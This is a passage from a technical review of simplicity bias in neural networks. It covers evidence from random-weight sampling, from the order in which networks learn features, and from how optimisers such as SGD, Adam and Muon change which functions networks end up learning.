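They then trained each network to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function and each kind of network. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds did badly.

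Networks with σ_w = 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while networks with σ_w = 8 typically learned a more complex one. Both fitted the training data perfectly, so a difference in training error cannot explain the difference in test error.

A further experiment shows that the capacity of the biased network matters little. The researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit and measured the error of the rest, this time with 100 training examples. For a learner without bias, the error grew in proportion to the limit, as classical theory predicts. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target made little difference, because the network rarely learned the functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 runs, training produced no solutions with a complexity much above 70 when σ_w = 1, and none much below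 70 when σ_w = 8.

Finally, the researchers turned to images, training fully connected tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing σ_w or the number of layers raised the test error on both datasets. On the MNIST images, they also used the critical sample ratio to measure the complexity of the functions computed by random ten-layer networks, and found that a larger σ_w made complex functions much more likely. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks more strongly biased toward simple functions lost part of their advantage, as they had on Boolean functions.

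This is much better evidence than a correlation, but changing σ_w also changes the starting point of training. In their replies to the journal's referees (*Peer Review File*), the researchers report that ReLU networks trained with a squared-error loss generalised worse when σ_w was larger. Since the bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with σ_w, the size of the initial weights can affect generalisation in some other way. However, the main experiments used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and ReLU networks trained with it still performed well at larger σ_w. The bias is therefore the more likely explanation for the tanh results, though the change in starting point may also have contributed.

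### Why a flat P(K) is enough

The network with σ_w = 8 is still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it computes each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But it generalises badly because there are so many complex functions.

The average probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Multiplying it by 10²⁵ gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each of those favoured functions would therefore appear about once in 30 trillion draws, while almost all draws produce complex functions.

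In *A brief note on simplicity bias*, Becker-Kahn calls a simplicity bias "pointwise" if any given simple function is more likely than any given complex one, and points out that this does not make a simple outcome likely. The network with σ_w = 8 has a strong pointwise bias but hardly ever produces a simple function. How often a network produces simple functions depends on P(K).

P(K) is the number of functions of complexity K multiplied by their average probability. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−αK), then

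P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat. With α = 0.8, a rise of 100 bits in complexity multiplies P(K) by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the sampler again produces almost only complex functions. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) is nearly flat in the network with σ_w = 1.

Zipf's law implies the same pattern. Under this law, the functions ranked between 2^k and 2^(k+1) have a combined probability of 1/128 for every k. If rank follows complexity, each of the 128 levels of complexity is equally likely. A function drawn uniformly at random would instead be in the most complex level half the time.

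So even the well-behaved network does not usually produce simple functions when its weights are random. About half of the functions drawn would be above the middle of the complexity range, because the bias toward simple functions only cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

A rough calculation shows why this is enough once there are training data. Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits. With a flat P(K), a random network computes it with probability about 2⁻²⁷, which is 2⁻²⁰ divided by the 128 levels. Patternless functions can also fit the 64 training examples, but if the network draws each patternless function about equally often, only one in 2⁶⁴ of those draws will fit. Among the networks that fit, those computing the target therefore outnumber those computing patternless functions by at least 2³⁷ to one, or more than 100 billion to one.

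The same calculation gives a less favorable result for σ_w = 8, where even the simplest functions have a probability of only about 2⁻⁴⁵. The probability of a moderately complex target can easily fall below 2⁻⁶⁴, and then the patternless functions outweigh it. The bias has to be strong enough for simple functions to outweigh patternless ones, but simple functions need not be the usual outcome of a random draw. A much stronger bias would make complex targets hard to find.

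Mingard and colleagues turn this reasoning into a prediction about trained networks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after seeing the data is proportional to its P(f) if it fits, and zero otherwise. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, that is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Grouping functions by complexity gives

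P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where the second factor is an average over the five functions of complexity K that come closest to the target. P(K) comes from random networks without any data, and the second factor from the target without any network. Their product matched the main features of the complexities that trained networks reached, for three targets, for several training-set sizes and for both values of σ_w. Using one function or fifty in place of five made little difference.

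It is less certain how closely the bias cancels the growth in the number of functions. In the summary of the first version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) called the bias "strong enough to counteract" this growth. In the published summary, they wrote that it "exactly" counteracts it. The curve of Lempel-Ziv scores is nearly flat, which supports the earlier wording better.

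### Whether sampling speaks for training

Bayesian sampling means drawing random weights, keeping only the draws that get every training example right, and recording how often each function appears among them. Nobody trains networks this way, but P(f) would still be a good guide to trained networks if gradient descent found each function about as often as Bayesian sampling does.

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 118 of the 128 inputs to a seven-bit target function, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fit any one training set. They compared how often training found each function with an estimate of how often Bayesian sampling would find it. The estimate used a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, though with some scatter.

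The researchers called this promising but listed reasons for caution. Plain stochastic gradient descent often failed to fit the training examples on this task, so they used Adam, a common variant, and a modified version that returns more often to examples the network has recently got wrong. The agreement was also considerably worse when they assumed a smaller spread for the random weights. The spread they measured in trained networks was about a tenth of what they had assumed elsewhere.

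They also tested the assumption indirectly, on images. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels the whole training set S of m examples correctly. If training resembles Bayesian sampling, the expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

On 10,000 MNIST digits sorted into two groups, the upper bound on the error of a convolutional network was 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the error was 32.0%. The bounds still rose and fell with the true errors across datasets and as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. But with the smaller spread measured in trained networks, every bound exceeded 50%. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling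 does.

A later paper with some of the same authors, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), extended the comparison to many datasets and architectures. Mingard and colleagues summarise its finding as a close match "to first order" and report a similar match for their own seven-bit networks.

Sampling can also replace training. In guess-and-check, a program draws random weights until the network fits the training set, then tests that network on new examples. Chiang and colleagues pursued this line of argument in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), claiming that generalisation can be explained "without the implicit bias of gradient descent". Mingard and colleagues count the paper among the studies that could not vary the bias towards simple functions. So even if randomly found networks generalise, some other property of the architecture might be responsible.

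Guess-and-check also becomes impractical very quickly as training sets grow. The 13.4% bound implies a P(S) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰ for those 10,000 digits, so the method would need about 10⁶²⁰ draws to fit them. For random labels, the average probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Random networks are thus vastly more likely to produce the true labels than random labels, but nobody can confirm this by sampling networks for a training set of that size.

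Becker-Kahn points out that if sampling and training do agree, someone who already believes that trained networks tend to find simple functions should credit the architecture and not the optimiser. The agreement doesn't by itself show that trained networks find simple functions, and he leaves that question open. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* similarly argues, from worked mathematical examples, that the optimiser affects training but is not the driving force behind simplicity bias.

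That conclusion is plausible for the basic fact that networks generalise, but much less so for differences between good networks and excellent ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which full-batch and stochastic gradient descent differed by at most a few percentage points of accuracy, which is small compared with the gap between any trained network and guessing. But practitioners care a lot about a few points. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect gradient descent to add useful biases, in particular through feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the data. Random sampling cannot measure how strong these biases are, and Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases of this kind.

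### What the referees disputed

The reviewers of the 2025 paper were divided. Referee 2 called a ten-layer network of width 40 on seven Boolean variables "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title that would limit the claim to that set-up. The referee also found the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 too limited to support a broader claim.

The authors replied that they had deliberately chosen a small system. They compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet that physicists use because it is easy to analyse and keeps the essential behaviour. They argued that a network that can represent 2¹²⁸ functions can overfit as badly as any large one, so it poses the same puzzle. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave very similar results. Referee 2 did not change the verdict, and the authors then added an experiment with 128 input bits.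 In that experiment, an ordinary network generalised on simple targets, networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all, and none of the networks generalised on complex targets.

Another reviewer, Referee 4, thought the seven-bit analysis was sound but doubted that the question was still open. In the usual mathematical limit, infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older approach that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Theory already predicts when kernel methods generalise. Each kernel has a set of basic patterns, some easier for it to learn than others, and it generalises well when a few of the easiest are enough to build the target.

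The authors accepted that this theory predicts the size of the error, but objected that it doesn't explain why networks and real tasks should match. They argued that explaining this requires considering all the functions a network could have learned but didn't, as their analysis of P(f) does. Referee 4 accepted the reply and recommended publication.

The two objections are hard to answer together. The authors' reply on scale relies partly on infinitely wide networks, which Referee 4 considered well understood. Their reply to Referee 4 depends on counting functions by complexity, which they could do properly only for small Boolean systems. Both replies are reasonable, but the evidence for the full argument, including the counting, still comes from small networks. The image experiments used fully connected networks and small training sets, and there the authors could show only that the pattern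 looked similar.

### Which designs have the bias

The experiments with tanh show that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. The strength of the bias depends on the activation function, the size of the weights, the depth and the way the inputs are encoded.

Weight size matters much less for ReLU than for tanh. In a ReLU network without thresholds, multiplying every weight in one layer by ten makes the final output ten times as large but doesn't change its sign, so the network computes the same Boolean function. In a tanh network, larger weights push the hidden units towards −1 or 1, where they act almost like switches, and this changes the function. With very small weights, a tanh network is nearly linear. Experiments run in answer to Referee 4 of the 2025 paper also covered spreads below 1, where P(K) stayed approximately flat. With ten layers, P(K) began to deviate noticeably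 from flat at about σ_w = 1.5.

Depth can strengthen or weaken the bias. In tanh networks with large weights, more layers make the network more chaotic and the bias weaker. For very wide ReLU networks without thresholds, Mingard and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that each extra layer lowers the average entropy of the functions or leaves it unchanged. In the limit of many layers, the two constant functions take up nearly all the probability. The bias and the number of functions therefore cannot cancel exactly in ReLU networks of every depth. Thresholds can also favor constant functions. When they are drawn from a wide enough distribution, they outweigh the inputs, and the perceptron outputs 1 for every input or 0 for every input.

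The bias towards low entropy disappears in a perceptron without a threshold if the inputs are coded with −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Every input then has an exact opposite, and the perceptron gives the two opposite answers because flipping all the signs in an input flips the sign of the weighted sum. It therefore maps exactly half of the inputs to 1, so every function it computes has the maximum entropy. The bias returns as one adds ReLU layers or widens the distribution of the threshold. Mingard and colleagues attribute this exception, the only one they found, to an unusual symmetry.

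*Neural Redshift*, by Teney and colleagues, is the broadest survey of design choices. It examined untrained networks with continuous inputs. Networks with ReLU and similar activations computed low-complexity functions whatever the size of their weights. With activations such as tanh or sine waves, complexity rose as the weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, also helped keep functions simple. Transformers get their simplicity bias from components like these. Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias, and that one can build architectures that favour almost any level of complexity. Researchers could therefore choose, or even learn, an activation function to suit the task.

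The designs with a strong bias towards simplicity are the ones in common use. This may be because engineers kept the components that worked on real data, and were unlikely to keep any that favoured needlessly complex functions.

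## Evidence from the order in which networks learn

Sampling random weights shows which functions an architecture is most likely to produce before training, but gradient descent may add further biases. Recording what a network learns first is one way to detect them. If training moves from simple functions to complex ones and stops once the network fits the examples, it should tend to stop at a fairly simple function. The mathematics of gradient descent gives two reasons to expect this order, and experiments on images and text broadly agree with it. But the order depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights.

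### Smooth patterns first

For a small change in the weights, a network's output on each example changes almost in proportion. Theorists therefore often replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, r is the list of errors on the training examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step of gradient descent then turns r into

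(I − ηK) r

where I is the identity matrix and K has a row and a column for every training example. The entry K_ij gives the effect that correcting example j has on the output for example i. It is large when both outputs depend on the weights in the same way. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel.

Some patterns of error keep their shape from step to step and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors of K, or modes. If K multiplies mode i by λ_i, each step multiplies the error along that mode by 1 − ηλ_i. After t small steps,

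error_i(t) ≈ error_i(0) × exp(−ηλ_i t)

So if one mode has ten times the λ of another, the network learns it ten times as fast.

An example with two neighbouring inputs shows why smooth modes usually have the larger λ. A step that corrects one output also moves the other, so in this example K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. One mode is the error that the two inputs share, with λ = 1.9, and the other is the error with opposite signs on the two inputs, with λ = 0.1. With η = 0.1, 1.5% of the shared error remains after 20 steps, compared with 82% of the opposite-sign error. A smooth function takes similar values on neighbouring inputs, so it consists mostly of shared modes, which gradient descent learns quickly. A function that varies rapidly takes different values on neighbouring inputs, and gradient descent is slow to learn those differences.

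This is spectral bias, the tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) cites half a dozen papers with evidence that networks first learn the lower frequencies of a target, or the modes with the largest λ. The argument implies a bias towards functions with low sensitivity rather than functions with short programs. Parity has a short program, but flipping any input bit changes its output, so it should be very slow to learn for any network in which inputs one bit apart have similar gradients.

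This pattern doesn't always hold, because λ depends on the architecture and on how the designer presents the data. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a forecasting model on a signal made of a slow wave and a fast one. The version that read the series in blocks of 16 values failed badly on the fast wave, while the version that read one value at a time could reproduce it. They attribute the difference mainly to how the model encodes the blocks.

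The linear approximation applies only when K stays roughly fixed, as it does when the network is very wide and its weights barely move. The loss then falls smoothly. When the weights start close to zero, K changes a lot during training, and the loss often falls in steps.

### Learning in steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, explained these steps in a network whose training equations can be solved exactly. The network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, so its output is W₂W₁x. It can compute only linear functions, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because the output depends on a product of weights.

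Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into separate patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The strength of a pattern, s, is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. For suitable starting weights the patterns do not interact, so one can follow each on its own. Let a be the weight that carries a pattern into the hidden layer and b the weight that carries it out. The learned strength is u = ab, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

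τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so each square is u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the error that remains. The factor u appears because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny neither can grow quickly. Learning therefore starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. The time the network needs to get from u₀ to u is

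t = (τ/2s) × ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

If u₀ = 0.01, u reaches half of s at (τ/8) × ln 399, or about 0.75τ, for a pattern of strength 4, and at (τ/2) × ln 99, or about 2.3τ, for a pattern of strength 1. At 0.75τ, the network has learned only 4% of the weaker pattern. It has learned 90% of the stronger pattern by 1.02τ, before it has learned 10% of the weaker one at 1.20τ.

With a single layer of weights, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and the network would learn half of either pattern in about 0.69τ. So in this example the order comes from having two layers. Starting from a smaller u₀ makes the steps more distinct. With u₀ = 0.000001, the network reaches the halfway points of the two patterns at 1.9τ and 6.9τ, but takes as long as before to go from 10% to 90% of each.

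Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs. They used a branching process to generate 1,000 output features for each input, so that the inputs formed a family tree. The formula closely matched the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights. A network with tanh units behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

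Each pattern the network learns adds one to the rank of the learned function, so by this measure the function becomes more complex during training. The network learns the strongest patterns first. Simplicity does not explain that order, because every pattern has rank one, whatever its strength.

### What carries over to other architectures

The flat stretches in the loss come from saddle points. At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as at a mountain pass. In the two-weight example, a = b = 0 is a saddle because the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training that starts near a saddle moves away slowly. The loss then drops quickly, and training may pass close to another saddle.

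*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and attention, the part of a transformer that draws information from other positions in the input. It measures a function's complexity by the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express it, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. For linear networks this number is the rank, and for ReLU networks it is the number of kinks in the function.

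They first prove that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones as points with zero gradient. For example, copying a hidden unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. These points are usually saddles, because the extra units could lower the loss. They also prove that two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and so stay equal, which means a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one for a long time. Finally, they give less formal reasons why the network gains only one or a few effective units each time training leaves a saddle.

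In linear networks this happens because, as already described, weights grow fastest along the strongest remaining pattern. The weights of all the hidden units grow in that direction together, so a network with 100 active units can compute a function that needs only one. Counting the non-zero weights would not reveal that the function is this simple.

In simplified attention without the usual softmax step, the separation comes from the random initial weights instead. A rough model is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head's weights. If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the larger reaches 1 at t = 49, when the smaller is still below 0.02. A small initial difference thus becomes a large one, and the network learns one head at a time.

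The two mechanisms imply different responses to changes in the set-up, and simulations showed these differences. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the gaps between the largest ones are smaller. Adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect. Making all the patterns equally strong only shortened the plateaus in attention, but in the linear network it removed every plateau except the initial one. A network of this kind can therefore jump from zero to full complexity when the patterns in its data are equally strong.

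The account has clear exceptions. Networks that start with large random weights generally do not learn in steps, although Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that large weights of low rank can also produce steps. With weights of intermediate size, the plateaus fade but complexity still rises approximately in order. Tanh networks start out much like linear ones, but probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general, because two tanh units with proportional weights do not act as one. The paper's analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, and for deeper ones it offers simulations and a conjecture.

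There is some theory for deep ReLU networks too. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times any other. This shows a preference for low rank, but the guarantee is mild because the factor is only 2 at layer 16.

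For Boolean functions, the order of learning depends on whether the target can be built up gradually. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure this with a quantity called the leap. With bits written as +1 and −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new bit to those already in use. The parity x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3, because the network must find all three bits at once. They conjecture that training time grows as d^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input bits. For 100 bits, this scaling gives roughly 10,000 for the first function and 1,000,000 for the second, although both have Fourier degree 3. They proved a version of the conjecture for some functions of normally distributed inputs, under further technical assumptions. If the conjecture holds generally, a complicated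 function that builds up from simpler parts can be much easier to learn than a short formula that does not.

### Measurements on images and text

Early experiments on ordinary networks suggested that they learn examples in a particular order. Refinetti and colleagues report that Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that small networks tend to fit the same examples during their first pass through the data, and conjectured that networks learn these "easy" examples first. Mangalam and Prabhu (2019) found that deep networks first learn the images that shallow models can also classify.

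Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) described this early function in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) first learned an essentially linear classifier, and only later used more complex features to improve. The researchers left open why this happens and which measure of complexity SGD increases over time. An early linear stage is compatible with several of the measures discussed above, so it does not distinguish between them.

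Later experiments tested which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. The simplest statistics of a class of photographs are its mean, which is the average image, and its covariance, which measures which pairs of pixels tend to be bright together. Edges and shapes depend on higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, four times from the same starting weights, once on CIFAR-10 and once on each of three artificial copies of the dataset. For the crudest copy, they drew the images in each class from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance, and with no higher-order structure. The other two copies came from image generators of increasing quality. They tested all four networks on real CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

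| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Random images with the right means and covariances | about 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | about 1,000 |
| Images from a large diffusion model | about 2,000 |

For about 50 steps, the higher-order structure of the real photographs made no difference to test accuracy. This is hard to explain if the network trained on photographs was already using shapes, though equal accuracy does not prove that the networks computed the same function. Refinetti and colleagues report the same tendency in other convolutional networks, in image transformers, and in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

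They also analyzed a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then turn to account for the covariances, and finally shift in response to fourth-order statistics. The neuron computes a linear boundary the whole time. This kind of experiment therefore measures the complexity of the statistics a network uses, which can increase without the function becoming more complex.

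In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them during training on altered ones. If a network uses only means and covariances, it should label a picture of a dog "goldfish" when these are changed to match the goldfish class, even though a person still sees a dog. It should also classify random images with the right means and covariances but no other structure as accurately as real ones.

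Both predictions held early in training. The effect of the altered statistics peaked after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, when ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, assigned more than 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images to the class whose means and covariances the images had been given. Guessing would give 10%. When the researchers altered only the distribution of each pixel, the effect peaked at about 500 steps. Accuracy on random images also peaked earlier when the images matched only single-pixel statistics than when they also matched covariances. On some datasets, certain networks briefly did better on images made of independent random pixels than on real photographs.

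The random images with CIFAR-10 covariances look nothing like aeroplanes or cats to a person, so the statistics that are simple for the network are different from the ones a person would use.

By the end of training, accuracy on the altered and random images had dropped, often below chance. The drop was small on MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits. Network size had very little effect on any of these curves.

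The same experiment works for text because counts of short word sequences correspond exactly to means and covariances, as Belrose and colleagues prove. They ran the experiment on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers published copies from many points in training. The test sequences were random tokens (words or pieces of words) that matched the training text in the frequencies of either single tokens or pairs of tokens.

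Loss on the single-token sequences reached its early low before loss on the pair sequences did. Both lows came between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000 before falling again, a second improvement that had not happened with images. Loss on sequences matched to runs of three or four tokens did not rise at any stage. Late in training, the largest model's predictions improved towards the end of each sequence, so Belrose and colleagues suggest that it had learned to pick up a sequence's statistics while processing it. Its late performance on the single-token and pair sequences resembles its early performance but probably comes from a different computation.

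*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace et al., 2024) extended this line of work to transformers. Zhang, Saxe and Latham cite it as evidence that the order appears across architectures.

To explain why networks might learn low-order statistics first, Belrose and colleagues write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each moment of the data. The terms of order n carry a factor of 1/n!, which is 1/2 for covariances, 1/6 for third-order statistics and 1/24 for fourth-order ones. The low-order terms therefore dominate at the start of training, and the higher ones grow in importance as the network adapts to them. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as intuition, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

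### The optimiser changes the order

The theory so far concerns plain gradient descent, but practitioners often train with other methods. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move nearly as far as weights with large ones. In sign descent, the simplest form of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction.

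*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change the learned function. Its artificial data have two informative inputs. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight vertical line, which uses only the first input, does almost as well.

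Gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network provably turns every hidden unit towards the first input, so the network learns the straight line. Suppose the gradient is 0.9 along the first input and 0.1 along the second. Gradient descent moves nine times as far along the first, and the imbalance reinforces itself. Sign descent moves equally far along both, and some of its units provably end up pointing diagonally, which gives a bent boundary. The proofs assume unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer. In experiments with finite data and a standard loss, Adam still learned the bent boundary, although it gained only 0.32 percentage points of accuracy in the main example.

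The differences were larger when the training data contained a shortcut, a simple rule that works in training and fails when conditions change. In one task, the network had to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, and each class had a small patch of its own colour in the corner. On test images with the colours swapped, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and one trained with Adam scored 86%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, against 84% for the Adam network, so by that measure its function was simpler.

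In one experiment, each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph determined the label, but the digit also matched the label in 95% of cases. On the hardest group of test images, accuracy was only 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. So both networks had learned something about the photographs, but the one trained with Adam had learned more. Because a simplicity bias can help when the test data are of the same kind as the training data, Vasudeva and colleagues do not conclude that Adam is better in general.

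Adam weakens the preference for the strongest feature in some tasks, but it does not remove every kind of early simplicity. Belrose and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt networks with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and these networks still used means and covariances before higher-order statistics.

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, departs further from gradient descent. It treats the update of each weight matrix as a sum of independent directions and makes them all the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version called Spectral GD.

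In the two-layer linear network, every direction in the update has size 1, so the weights a and b now grow at a constant rate, whatever the strength of the pattern. If they start near zero, then u = t² in suitable units, and the network has learned the whole of a pattern of strength s at t = √s. It finishes learning a pattern of strength 1 at t = 1, before a pattern of strength 4 at t = 2. The table gives the time at which the network has learned half of each pattern, starting from u₀ = 0.01. The units of time differ between optimisers, so only the order within a row matters.

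| Network and optimiser | Pattern of strength 4 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, gradient descent | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| Two layers, Spectral GD | 1.31 | 0.61 |

Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for simplified attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time while Spectral GD learns them all together. Learning the heads together avoids the saddles, which is one reason Spectral GD is fast.

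They then tested how losing this order affects generalisation. In their "routing" task, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output share a hidden layer, and the underlying rule is the same for every combination. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and Spectral GD both fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD got the other 35 right. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the rank the rule requires, while Spectral GD's had a much higher effective rank. Both networks interpolated the training data, so the optimiser alone determined which function each learned outside it.

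A small transformer gave a similar result. The researchers trained it to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The version trained with SGD did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, but the version trained with full Muon did poorly.

The comparison is less one-sided when the data contain a shortcut. The researchers added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that revealed the label. By most measures, finding the pixel is a simpler rule than recognising handwriting. Yet the network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting for much longer than the one trained with Muon. By the end of training, when the two cues conflicted, the SGD network followed the handwriting more than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon.

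This partly reconciles the paper with that of Vasudeva and colleagues, where SGD relied on the shortcut more than Adam did. Gradient descent favours the feature with the strongest signal, which helps or harms depending on whether that feature is the intended one. So when networks are said to learn simple things first, they are often learning the things with the strongest signal first. The two coincide when the broad, simple structure of the data is also its strongest signal, as it seems to be for the average colours of photographs.

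These experiments are small and use tasks chosen to expose a weakness. Dragutinović and colleagues say the experiments don't settle how Muon behaves at larger scale. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large models reliably with SGD. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the theory is clearest for SGD, which developers don't use to train the largest models.

### From a simple start to a simple result

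A network that learns simple functions first can still end up with a very complicated one. In Saxe and colleagues' equations, once training has converged, a linear network with enough hidden units has learned every pattern in the training data, including any produced by noise. A pattern's strength affects only how long the network takes to learn it.

Suppose the data contain a real pattern of strength 4 and a noise pattern of strength 0.2, with u₀ = 0.01 for both. At t = 2τ, the network has learned more than 99.9% of the real pattern and about 10% of the noise. By t = 15τ, it has also learned more than 95% of the noise. The learned function is close to rank one at 2τ and has rank two at 15τ.

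Early stopping uses this gap. The practitioner measures the error on held-out examples during training and stops when it no longer falls. In the linearised setting, a network stopped after T steps has learned a share 1 − exp(−ηλ_i T) of mode i, which is nearly all of the smooth modes and little of the wiggly ones. Stopping early therefore biases the final function toward the smooth modes, which the network learns first.

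Without it, the early simplicity may disappear. The networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on partly wrong labels eventually fit all of them, which no simple function does. In the experiments by Belrose and colleagues, many networks had stopped following their early rule on the altered images by the end of training, so they had done more than add finer detail to it.

Training can also stop on its own, because the gradient vanishes once the error is zero. In the routing task, SGD ran until it fitted the data perfectly and still ended with a low-rank solution, because the underlying rule was simple and the labels were clean. With noisy labels, no simple function fits all the data, so a network that learns the simple part first will keep it uncorrupted only if someone stops training before the network fits the noise.

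## Evidence from tests where a simple and a complex rule compete

The order of learning is indirect evidence about the function a network ends up with. A more direct test is to train a network on data in which a simple cue and a complex cue both predict the label, so the network can fit the data with either. After training, the researcher shuffles one cue among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network was relying on that cue, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network was ignoring it.

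### Networks that ignore the harder cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their artificial datasets, each input is a list of 50 numbers. The simple cue is a number that is above 0.1 for one class and below −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The complex cues, called "slabs", are numbers for which the two classes alternate over several separate intervals. With five intervals, separating the classes takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity by the number of thresholds it needs, which they can count before training any network.

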